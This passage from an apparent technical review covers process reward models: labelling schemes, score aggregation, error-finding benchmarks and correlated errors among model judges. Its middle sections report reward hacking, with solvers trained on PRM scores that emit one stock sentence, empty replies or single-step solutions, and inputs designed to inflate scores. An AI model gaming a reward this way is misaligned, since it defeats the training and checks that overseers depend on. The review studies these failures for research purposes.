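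Jia and colleagues settled on combining the step estimates in a weighted average, with each step's weight proportional to exp(p/α), where p is the estimate for that step. A plain average gives every step the same share of the blame. The maximum seems more sensible, because one bad step is enough to spoil a solution, but when they used it, the PRM soon made meaningful predictions only at the last step and so had turned into an ORM. In the weighted average, a small α brings the result close to the maximum, and a large one brings it close to the plain average. For estimates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 and an α of 0.1, the result is 0.67, compared with a maximum of 0.70 and a plain average of 0.47.

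Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with a small enough α, the correct step labels minimise the loss. The proof requires a label for whether the solution contains an error, but their experiments used the final answer instead. A solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step therefore trains the PRM to score the wrong step as correct.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine human labels with final answers and allow for solvers that correct themselves. For each step, their PRM estimates a break probability, that the step spoils reasoning that was sound, and a repair probability, that it fixes reasoning that was not. The probability that the reasoning is sound after a step is then

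new score = old score × (1 − break) + (1 − old score) × repair.

Suppose the baker's solution has a score of 0.05 after the faulty subtraction. If the next step halves 46, with break and repair probabilities of 0.02 each, the score stays low at 0.07. If the next step instead corrects the mistake by restoring 36, with a repair probability of 0.90, the score rises to 0.90. Human labellers for PRM800K mostly stopped at the first error, so the model has to learn about repairs mainly from the final answers.

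Pisano and Navigli avoid both people and language models as labellers. They use planning puzzles, such as moving discs in the Tower of Hanoi, for which a program can find the best solution and check every move. A move gets

- 0 if the rules forbid it,
- 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable,
- 0.5 if the best plan from there has to go back to an earlier position,
- 0.75 if it is allowed but not part of a best plan,
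- 1 if it is part of a best plan.

The program labelled about a million steps from eleven kinds of puzzle. These labels are precise, but they reward efficiency as well as correctness, and puzzle moves are not much like the steps of an essay or a physics solution. Pisano and Navigli still report that adding this data to PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd*'s data improved PRMs on mathematics and on other reasoning.

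Proof tools can provide similarly exact labels when each line of a solution names the rule that justifies it. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a short logic proof in this form. The hard part is translating ordinary reasoning into this form without changing its meaning.

### From step scores to one score

To compare whole solutions, a system has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Suppose a PRM scores four steps at 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.90.

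| Rule | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.31 | Each score is the probability that the step is right if the earlier steps are |
| Minimum | 0.40 | A solution is as good as its worst step |
| Last score | 0.90 | Each score already takes account of everything before it |

The choice can change which solution ranks higher. A second solution that scores 0.80 on all four steps would have a product of 0.41, and its minimum and last score would both be 0.80. It would rank above the first solution by product or minimum, but below it by last score.

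The product also penalises length. Five steps at 0.97 each give 0.86, while twenty give 0.54, even though no single step scores lower. The minimum avoids this problem but treats a solution with one doubtful step the same as a solution with five.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on how the developers made the labels. If the scores forecast whether the final answer will be correct, a rise from 0.40 to 0.90 may mean that the solver got past a difficult step, and multiplying the forecasts would count the same doubt several times. If the scores measure whether each step is correct, good later steps do not make up for a bad one, and using only the last score would hide the error. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on labels from sampled continuations, while the product and the minimum worked better with human or judge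 labels. By that standard, Wang and colleagues probably chose the wrong rule for *Math-Shepherd*, since they used sampled labels and took the minimum.

With Lightman's PRM, accuracy barely depended on whether a solution's score was the product or the minimum of its step scores. The product gave 78.2% and the minimum 77.6% when neutral steps counted as positive, and 77.4% and 77.8% respectively when they counted as negative.

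### Choosing, searching and training

The simplest use of a PRM is to choose among finished solutions. The solver writes N of them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A variant adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If two solutions to the baker's problem give 18, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and three give 23, with scores of 0.3 each, the totals are 1.1 and 0.9, so the system picks 18, although a plain vote would have chosen 23. Uesato and colleagues found this variant slightly better than taking the highest-scoring solution.

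A system can also decline to answer when even the best score is low. When Uesato and colleagues let theirs skip the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of wrong answers among the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. This use is the closest to an external check, because readers can see which solutions to distrust.

In guided search, the PRM scores a solution while the solver is still writing it. The solver proposes several next steps, the system keeps those with the best scores, and the solver continues from them. This can save computation by dropping bad starts early, but a mistaken score can also make the system discard the only step that would have led to a correct answer. In early experiments by Uesato and colleagues, choosing step by step gave an error rate 1 to 2 percentage points higher than choosing among finished solutions.

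During training, the PRM's scores can serve as rewards for the solver. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a small model, Mistral-7B, at the end of each step, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. It reached 81.8% when an ORM rewarded only the finished solution. Step rewards are especially useful on hard problems, where every attempt may fail. Many current training methods compare several attempts at the same problem, and Gan and colleagues point out that if all of them are wrong, they all get the same reward for the final answer and the solver learns nothing. A PRM can still give a higher score to an attempt that went wrong only near the end. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a PRM in just these cases, and warns that relying on one as the main reward can lead to reward hacking, where the solver learns to raise the score without reasoning better.

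### PRMs that reason before they score

The PRMs described so far return scores without explanation. A generative PRM first writes out its check of a step and then gives a verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls these the "think" and "judge" stages. A generative PRM is much like a critic, except that it must give a verdict on every step. To get a numerical score, developers can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "correct" when it gives its verdict.

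Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, first asked existing reasoning models, with no further training, to check solutions. The results were unreliable. Some models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached their length limit. Changing a few words of the instructions could also shift the score on a test by 3 to 4 points.

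The researchers then had one of these models, QwQ-32B-Preview, check solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 checks that were reasonably short, followed the required format and agreed with the human label on every step. Fine-tuning on these checks took a few hours on one chip and needed 8,000 human step labels, about 1% of PRM800K. The resulting PRMs, called ThinkPRM, were better at finding errors than PRMs that had learned from all of PRM800K without writing out their reasoning.

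In one example, a solution gives the surface area of a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a 1 × 1 × 1 cube cut from a corner. Its second step says that the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones. ThinkPRM writes out a check of this claim that describes the cut corner, confirms the count and marks the step correct, so a person can follow the argument and disagree with it.

Generative PRMs can also use more computation on a difficult solution. A developer can sample several checks and combine their verdicts, or tell the model to look again before it decides. However, each check may take thousands of tokens, while an ordinary PRM scores all the steps in one pass. The filter compared only the verdicts with human labels, so some of the 1,000 checks may have reached the right verdict for a bad reason. The PRM's explanations are therefore useful evidence, but they still need checking.

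### What a PRM inherits from other models

A PRM depends on other models whether or not it writes out its reasoning. It starts as a copy of a base model and learns from solutions that a solver model wrote, and its labels may also come from a model.

| PRM | Base model | Solutions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | People |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2, Llemma or Mistral | Small open models | Continuations, mostly by Llemma-7B |
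| Zhang and colleagues, final version | Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math | Continuations by Qwen2.5-Math, filtered by a Qwen2.5 judge |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen-based reasoning models | GPT-4, from PRM800K | Checks by QwQ, filtered with human labels |

The base model limits what a PRM can recognise, because fine-tuning on step labels probably adds little knowledge. One error that Lightman's PRM missed may be an example. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solver had to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. It counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, and answered 1/6. But after Alice's move Bob has two balls of the colour she gave him, and returning either one makes the contents match, so the answer is 10/30,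 or 1/3. The solver and the PRM were both built from GPT-4. People make this mistake too, so the case does not prove that the shared base model caused the PRM to miss it.

Labels also pass on the weaknesses of the model that produced them. A completer from the solver's family may struggle with the same unusual but valid methods as the solver, and steps that use those methods would then be wrongly marked as bad. One PRM can also pass errors to another. Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label the data for their smaller experiments, so the smaller PRMs were trained to treat any kind of error it regularly missed as correct.

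A PRM learns mostly about the kinds of error in its training data, so it can help to train it on solutions similar to the solver's. Wang and colleagues found that their automatic labels produced a better PRM for their Llama solver than PRM800K did. They attribute this partly to having four times as much data and partly to PRM800K's use of GPT-4 solutions, which differ from Llama's. A PRM trained without examples of a solver's typical mistakes may miss them, even if its labels are independent of the solver.

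A developer who wants a more independent PRM would therefore do better to change the base model or the labels than to avoid the solver's own solutions. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly consider rewards in general more open to correlated errors the less they rest on independent evidence. In Zhang's final PRM, the base model, the solutions, the continuations and the judge all came from the Qwen family, and the main independent evidence was the list of known final answers.

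## How reliable are process reward models?

A reliable PRM finds real errors in solutions, including solutions unlike those it learned from. If a solver trains on its scores, a rise in the scores should also mean that the reasoning has improved. PRMs now find errors fairly well in mathematics and much less well elsewhere, but when solvers train on their scores, the scores often rise without the reasoning improving.

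### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level, written by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Up to five experts with doctoral-level training checked each solution and marked its first wrong step, or marked the whole solution as sound. The researchers required three experts to agree, and they discarded about 30% of the solutions checked, mostly for lack of such agreement.

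One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solver correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that cos θ equals cos (180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and answers 28 instead of 152. A checker gets credit only if it names the step with that claim. If a is the share of flawed solutions where the checker names the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes, then

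score = 2 × a × b / (a + b).

This score is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A checker with 50% accuracy on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones scores 64%, and a checker that flags everything or passes everything scores 0.

Zheng and colleagues compared PRMs with general models that they prompted to act as critics. Their results are now history.

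| Checker | GSM8K | Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o as critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini as critic | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues partly blame labels that come from sampled continuations, because right answers hide more wrong steps as problems get harder. Among solutions with right answers, the share with a wrong step rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. (Lee and Hockenmaier's figure for olympiad problems is this last one.)

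The comparison also put PRMs at a disadvantage because most of them were small. Training on PRM800K's human step labels raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 19.9 as a prompted critic to 56.5. The critics that beat this trained model were larger or had been trained to reason at length.

### Outside mathematics

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer checkers on ProcessBench and on a new set of 3,595 solutions, which covers four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Fifteen models wrote the solutions, and people with a bachelor's degree marked the first error. The new set is scored the same way as ProcessBench.

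| Checker | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM, 8B, trained on several subjects | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning off | 59.3 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning on | 75.7 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extended reasoning on | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, extended reasoning on | 84.4 | 64.4 |

In mathematics, the 7B Qwen PRM does nearly as well as a newer general model of about the same size that reasons before it judges, and it uses much less compute. Outside mathematics, this advantage disappears. On LSR-Ben, the largest PRM scores less than half of what it scores on ProcessBench, and the 8B general model beats it. On abductive reasoning (working back from an observation to its likely cause), the 72B PRM scores 8.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 71.4.

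Training on subjects besides mathematics helps somewhat. VersaPRM scores far below the 7B Qwen PRM in mathematics but above it on LSR-Ben. The PRM that Pisano and Navigli trained with planning puzzles scored 28.8 on LSR-Ben, only slightly more than the Qwen PRM of the same size. Sun and colleagues did not test ThinkPRM, which writes out its check of each step and might do better.

PRMs and general models also tend to fail in different ways. On flawed solutions, the four best PRMs missed the first error in 53% of cases on average and wrongly flagged an earlier step in 23%. The four best general models, with extended reasoning off, missed it in 27% and flagged an earlier step in 29%. PRMs did worst on errors of knowledge, missing 67% of them. One would expect this if training on step labels teaches a model to check algebra but adds few facts about biology or physics.

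Small differences near the top of ProcessBench probably mean little. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored lower than o1-mini, a much older model, did in Zheng and colleagues' study. The two studies may have used different prompts, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the expert labels may be wrong, especially on the hardest problems.

A high ProcessBench score also does not guarantee that a PRM is better at choosing answers. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) had ten PRMs each pick the best of eight solutions to the same problems. Their average accuracies were all between 60.0% and 60.8%, even though one PRM had scored 26.6 on ProcessBench and another 73.5. A perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%. To choose well, a PRM only has to score right solutions above wrong ones, and it can do that without locating the error. Locating the error is harder,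 but a PRM must do it to show a person which step to distrust.

### When the final answer is right

About three quarters of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench also have a wrong final answer. A checker that solves the problem itself will often detect the wrong answer, which shows that the solution contains an error to locate.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, removed this clue. They took sound solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the right answer. They deleted a necessary premise from the question or an essential step from the solution, shuffled the steps, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Six reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws.

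The six models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They correctly judged an average of 91.9% of the sound solutions and 95.8% of those where both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. When the reasoning was wrong but the answer was right, GPT-5.4 found a flaw in 47.9% of the solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six, found one in 78.6%.

In one example, a solution works out how many hours of a 52-hour show Jake watches on Friday, but it starts with the last calculation, using numbers it derives only in later lines. GPT-5.4 solved the problem itself, got the same answer, noted that the order was scrambled and gave full marks. The instructions had told the models to treat such disorder as a flaw, but every line of the solution is true, and some teachers would give it full marks too. The models caught most of the circular arguments. They would therefore probably accept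 a false step less often than their low scores suggest.

There is good evidence that a right answer itself influences the verdict. The models often solved the problem first, then overlooked odd steps or made up unfounded justifications for them, and these justifications disappeared when the answer was wrong. In small open models, replacing the internal activity from a right answer with that from a wrong one flipped verdicts. Yeadon and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they told checkers that a wrong answer was correct.

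People were less affected than the models. A group of 195 adults solved 80.8% of problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions. The comparison is rough because their problems all came from GSM8K, while the models also had harder ones.

The researchers report similar failures in PRMs. The cause may be different, because a PRM scores each step without access to later steps, which usually include the final answer. Its training data may contain too few solutions with missing or shuffled steps, since solvers' mistakes are more often false statements.

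### Proofs at research level

ProcessBench stops at olympiad problems. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, from June 2026, goes further, though it uses a prompted agent instead of a PRM. For each step of a proof, the agent has to write a more detailed derivation that follows the same route. It lists what the step takes from earlier in the proof and which outside theorems it uses, and each outside theorem needs a proof or a precise source. The agent then gives the step one of three labels:

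- verified, if the derivation is complete,
- flawed, if the agent can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference,
- open, if it can do neither.

The agent accepts a proof only when every step is verified. If five rounds in a row bring no progress, it rejects the proof even though it has found no definite error. This makes false acceptances less likely but false rejections more likely. The table gives averages over three runs on the 21 proofs.

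| Checker | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Strict agent | 8 | 10 |

The strict agent judged 18 proofs correctly, as many as plain sentence-by-sentence reading. It was the only one of the four to reject all ten invalid proofs, but ten are too few to show that it rarely accepts an invalid proof. An agent that accepted a quarter of all invalid proofs would still reject ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

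Two of the three valid proofs it rejected divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The formal definition allows those entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are positive. Whether these rejections count as errors depends on who will read the proofs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. The paper suggests that Gemini may have learned from public discussions of these proofs, in which case the result is weak evidence of its ability to check proofs. Otherwise, the elaborate procedure was unnecessary for a strong enough model.

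### Why DeepSeek set PRMs aside

So far the PRMs have judged solutions that nobody wrote to please them. This changes when a solver trains on their scores. In January 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1*, listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts to improve reasoning. They gave three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is right. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling is too slow to scale up.
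- A solver that trains on a PRM's scores ends up reward hacking, and retraining the PRM to keep up adds cost and complexity.

DeepSeek accepted that process reward models (PRMs) can help to rank answers or guide a search, but thought the benefit too small to justify the extra computation. It trained R1's reasoning mainly with rewards for final answers that a program could check.

Labelling has since become less of a problem. ThinkPRM needed about 1% of PRM800K's labels, and Gadetsky and colleagues used none. DeepSeek itself went back to rewarding the quality of reasoning in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, although the proof critic it used scores whole proofs rather than individual steps. Defining a step is still difficult. ProcessBench and LSR-Ben used a language model to divide every solution into steps, which works for a fixed test, but a solver in training may control where each step ends. Reward hacking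 also remains a problem, and two studies from 2026 show what it looks like.

### High scores for bad solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two lines of open PRMs, Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They first altered finished solutions or their questions and measured how far the scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Average fall, Qwen 7B | Average fall, Skywork 7B |
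|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Invented premise added to the solution | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated question | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Question removed | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Rewording a solution had little effect on either PRM's scores, as it should, and changing its length had almost as little. The PRMs responded much less consistently to changes that should matter. For example, a solution about Jeff's walk to work should score close to 0 when the question is about the length of a rope, but such mismatches lowered both PRMs' scores only slightly on average. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalised these mismatches and Qwen largely did not, but in their averages Qwen's scores fell more, so it is unclear which PRM detects mismatches better.

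Skywork's scores change little in response to invented premises, which may be partly reasonable. The scores estimate the chance that the solver will reach the right answer, and one of the invented premises, "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20", may not prevent that.

Inputs designed to inflate scores worked very well on the smallest Skywork PRM, only slightly on the 7B version, and not at all reliably on the Qwen PRM.

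Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small solver, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME competition with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the smallest Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. By then the solver answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The paper's abstract gives a reward of over 0.9, which is correct only for the Qwen PRM.

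To find out how much of Skywork's reward came from style, the researchers had another model reword the trained solver's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition. The average score had been 0.246 before training and was 0.641 after it. Rewording brought it down to 0.472, so style accounted for

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

of the gain. The other 57% survived rewording, but that does not make it better reasoning, because the solver was still getting almost every training problem wrong. Ordinary rewording had barely moved the 7B Skywork PRM's scores. Training may have led the solver to phrases that this smaller PRM overrates and that ordinary solutions seldom contain.

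### Do PRMs only detect fluency?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing instead of checking the reasoning. This is plausible for the smallest Skywork PRM, but their results are evidence against it for the Qwen PRM. The Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers in a question were changed, even though this leaves the solution exactly as fluent. It also resisted the inputs designed to inflate its score.

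The sentence that earned 1.0 from the Qwen PRM also contains no errors. This PRM scores each step for correctness, and the reward was the lowest step score, so a solver could avoid a low reward by making no claims. The PRM did roughly what its developers had trained it to do. The mistake was using its score as the whole reward, because that reward did not require the solver to finish the problem.

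The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because AIME problems are too hard for this solver. *VeriGate* reports that the same model scored between 0% and 3.3% on AIME after training with any of several rewards, including rewards for final answers. Tiwari and colleagues therefore show that a PRM's scores can rise without any improvement in reasoning, but not that a more capable solver would learn nothing from those scores.

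### Different labels, different hacks

Gadetsky and colleagues used more capable solvers and somewhat easier problems. Their unsupervised PRM learns from a language model's estimates of whether steps are right, without human labels or known answers. For comparison, they trained a supervised PRM from the same base model on the same solutions, but with PRM800K's human labels. Each PRM supplied the rewards for three Qwen2.5 solvers.

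| Solver | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty replies from about iteration 30 | One correct step, then nothing, from about iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Empty replies before iteration 50 | No hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty replies after several hundred iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |

The supervised PRM gave the empty replies a reward of about 0.65. The unsupervised PRM gave 0.99 to a reply that correctly split the equation |2n − 7| = 3 into 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3 and then stopped. That reply is at least true and relevant, but it is little help to someone who wants the answer.

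The PRM was useful where hacking did not occur. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended up about 4 percentage points more accurate when trained with the unsupervised PRM than with rewards for final answers. These results suggest that hacking is not inevitable, although the solvers might have started to hack if training had continued.

Surprisingly, the PRM without human labels was harder to hack, even though it is not especially good at finding errors. Its ProcessBench scores average about 48, well below those of the best supervised PRMs. To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM with ordinary supervision on labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. With this third PRM, Qwen2.5-7B no longer gave empty replies but wrote the entire solution as one long step. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method, at least for this solver.

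A solution written as one long step may well be correct, but the PRM can give it only one score, which does not show where an error lies. This is the difficulty DeepSeek had with defining a step in practice, because the solver's output sets the step boundaries, and here they work in the solver's favour.

Gadetsky and colleagues added rewards for correct final answers on 10% of the training problems, but this did not reliably delay reward hacking. With the supervised PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started hacking sooner when these rewards were added.

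### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* uses the process reward model's scores only for problems where all of the solver's attempts end in a wrong answer, and bases the reward on final answers alone for the rest. Before training, a 1.5B solver got every attempt wrong on 45.6% of the MATH problems.

For those problems, the method first gives each step a credit:

credit of a step = its PRM score + the PRM scores of all later steps in that attempt.

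It then subtracts the average credit over all steps of all attempts at the problem, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one attempt has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.9 and 0.2. The credits are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first attempt and 1.1 and 0.2 for the second, and their average is 0.82. Both opening steps scored 0.9, but training encourages the first attempt's opening step more strongly because a better step followed it.

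Subtracting the average also keeps a solver from gaining through a writing style that raises every credit by the same amount, because the average rises equally. It does not prevent hacking that helps some attempts more than others. For example, a solver could pad an attempt with harmless extra steps, each of which would add to the credit of the steps before it.

The table gives the 1.5B solver's accuracy, averaged over six mathematics tests.

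| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8% |
| PRM only, one combined score per solution | 10.0% |
| The same PRM score, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| *VeriGate*'s step credits on every problem | 21.7% |
| *VeriGate* | 27.8% |

Restricting when the PRM counts provides most of the benefit, raising accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7% on its own. The paper's headline gains of about 20% for the 1.5B solver and 12% for a 7B one are averages of relative improvements. The gains over training on final answers alone are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. An improved version of final-answer training reached 26.6% with the smaller solver, about one point below *VeriGate*.

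The paper also uses a second PRM to look for hacking. On a set of hard problems, the solver trained only on the Qwen PRM's scores scored 0.51 with that PRM but 0.03 with *Math-Shepherd*'s. The solver trained with *VeriGate* scored 0.20 and 0.14, so it had adapted less to one PRM's quirks. But it did not solve more of these problems, and both solvers were right less than 2% of the time.

*VeriGate* needs known final answers, so it cannot be used for most proofs or open-ended questions. It also relies on the PRM for the problems where the PRM's scores are least trustworthy. In the paper's comparison, those scores matched the correctness of solutions reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder sets. If the solver fails every attempt at a problem, the problem may be too hard for the PRM as well.

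## How often do different models make the same mistakes?

A checker may fail on the same problems as the solver, and a second checker may miss the same errors as the first. The value of adding a second model therefore depends on both how often each model fails and how often they fail on the same items.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of the errors in a set of solutions. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, both miss 10.4%. For two checkers with the same miss rate p and an error correlation of ρ,

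share of errors that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

The term p² is the overlap that chance alone would produce. Correlation adds the rest, here 0.4 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 6.4%. If the correlation is 0, knowing which errors one checker missed doesn't help predict which ones the other missed. The second checker catches no additional errors if the correlation is 1, because both checkers then miss exactly the same ones.

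Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 200. An independent second checker would miss 40 of those, while the correlated one misses 104, or more than half. The same calculation applies to a solver and a checker. If each would get 20% of the questions wrong on its own, with a correlation of 0.4, the checker would also fail on 52% of the questions the solver gets wrong. A checker can sometimes spot a bad step in a problem it could not solve, so it may catch some of those errors, but it is weaker on the questions where the solver most needs checking.

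Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for checkers with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂:

share of errors that both miss = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂)).

The share of errors that both checkers miss can never exceed the share that the better checker misses. If one checker misses 10% of errors and the other misses 5%, both miss 0.5% of errors if their misses are independent, and 5% at worst. This share can vary tenfold while each checker's accuracy stays the same, so two separate accuracy figures do not show how many errors will get past both.

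### Nine judges, about two votes

For larger panels, researchers often convert the correlation into an effective number of checkers. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, who worked on surveys, where five members of one household usually provide less information than five strangers. For k checkers whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ,

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

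The average of k independent votes has 1/k the variance of a single vote. A correlation of φ between votes cancels part of that benefit by multiplying the variance of the average by 1 + (k − 1) × φ. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation (φ) of 0.391 among nine models. The number of effective votes is therefore 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since this number cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

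| Number of checkers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number at φ = 0.391 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.37 | 2.52 |

At this correlation, the twelve checks that all missed the error in the draft on the Manin constant would have been equivalent to about 2.3 independent checks. If each check had a 20% chance of finding the error, all twelve would miss it very roughly 60% of the time, compared with 7% if the checks were independent. The true correlation was probably higher, because the twelve checks used only two models.

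Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for a short story's events. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally between those on which people had low, medium and high disagreement. On a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two answers to a prompt.

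Kohli simulated votes to estimate how well independent judges would have done. Each simulated judge made the same kinds of error as the corresponding real judge, at the same rates, on items with a similar level of human disagreement, but its votes did not depend on the other judges' votes.

| Test | Effective number | Majority vote | Best single judge | Vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
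| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel's vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate on the three sentence datasets, and 7 points less accurate on RewardBench, than predicted for judges whose errors were independent. The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other datasets, but finding the best judge requires the correct labels. The average judge on MNLI was right about 67.5% of the time, so a user who didn't know which judge to trust would still have gained 4 or 5 points by using the vote.

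All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous votes were still more reliable than split votes, which were right only 63.1% of the time.

Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output barely affected the correlation. Asking the judges to write out a chain of thought raised it from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. At least for these models, explaining their verdicts did not make the judges more independent.

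### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

Kohli counted two judges as failing together even if they gave different wrong labels. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) asked more narrowly how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This matters because a checker that would have given the same wrong answer as the solver is likely to accept that answer.

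One study used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong on a Hugging Face question, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

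Kim and colleagues then estimated how agreement varied with the characteristics of each pair.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

When two models were both wrong on HELM, their accuracy made far more difference to how often they agreed than a shared developer did. On Hugging Face, models with the same developer and architecture agreed more than high accuracy alone would predict. These characteristics left much of the variation in agreement unexplained. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, for instance, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

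The result also held beyond exams, in a third dataset where twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different developers, the correlation between their deviations from human ratings was about 0.65. These ratings are subjective, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion.

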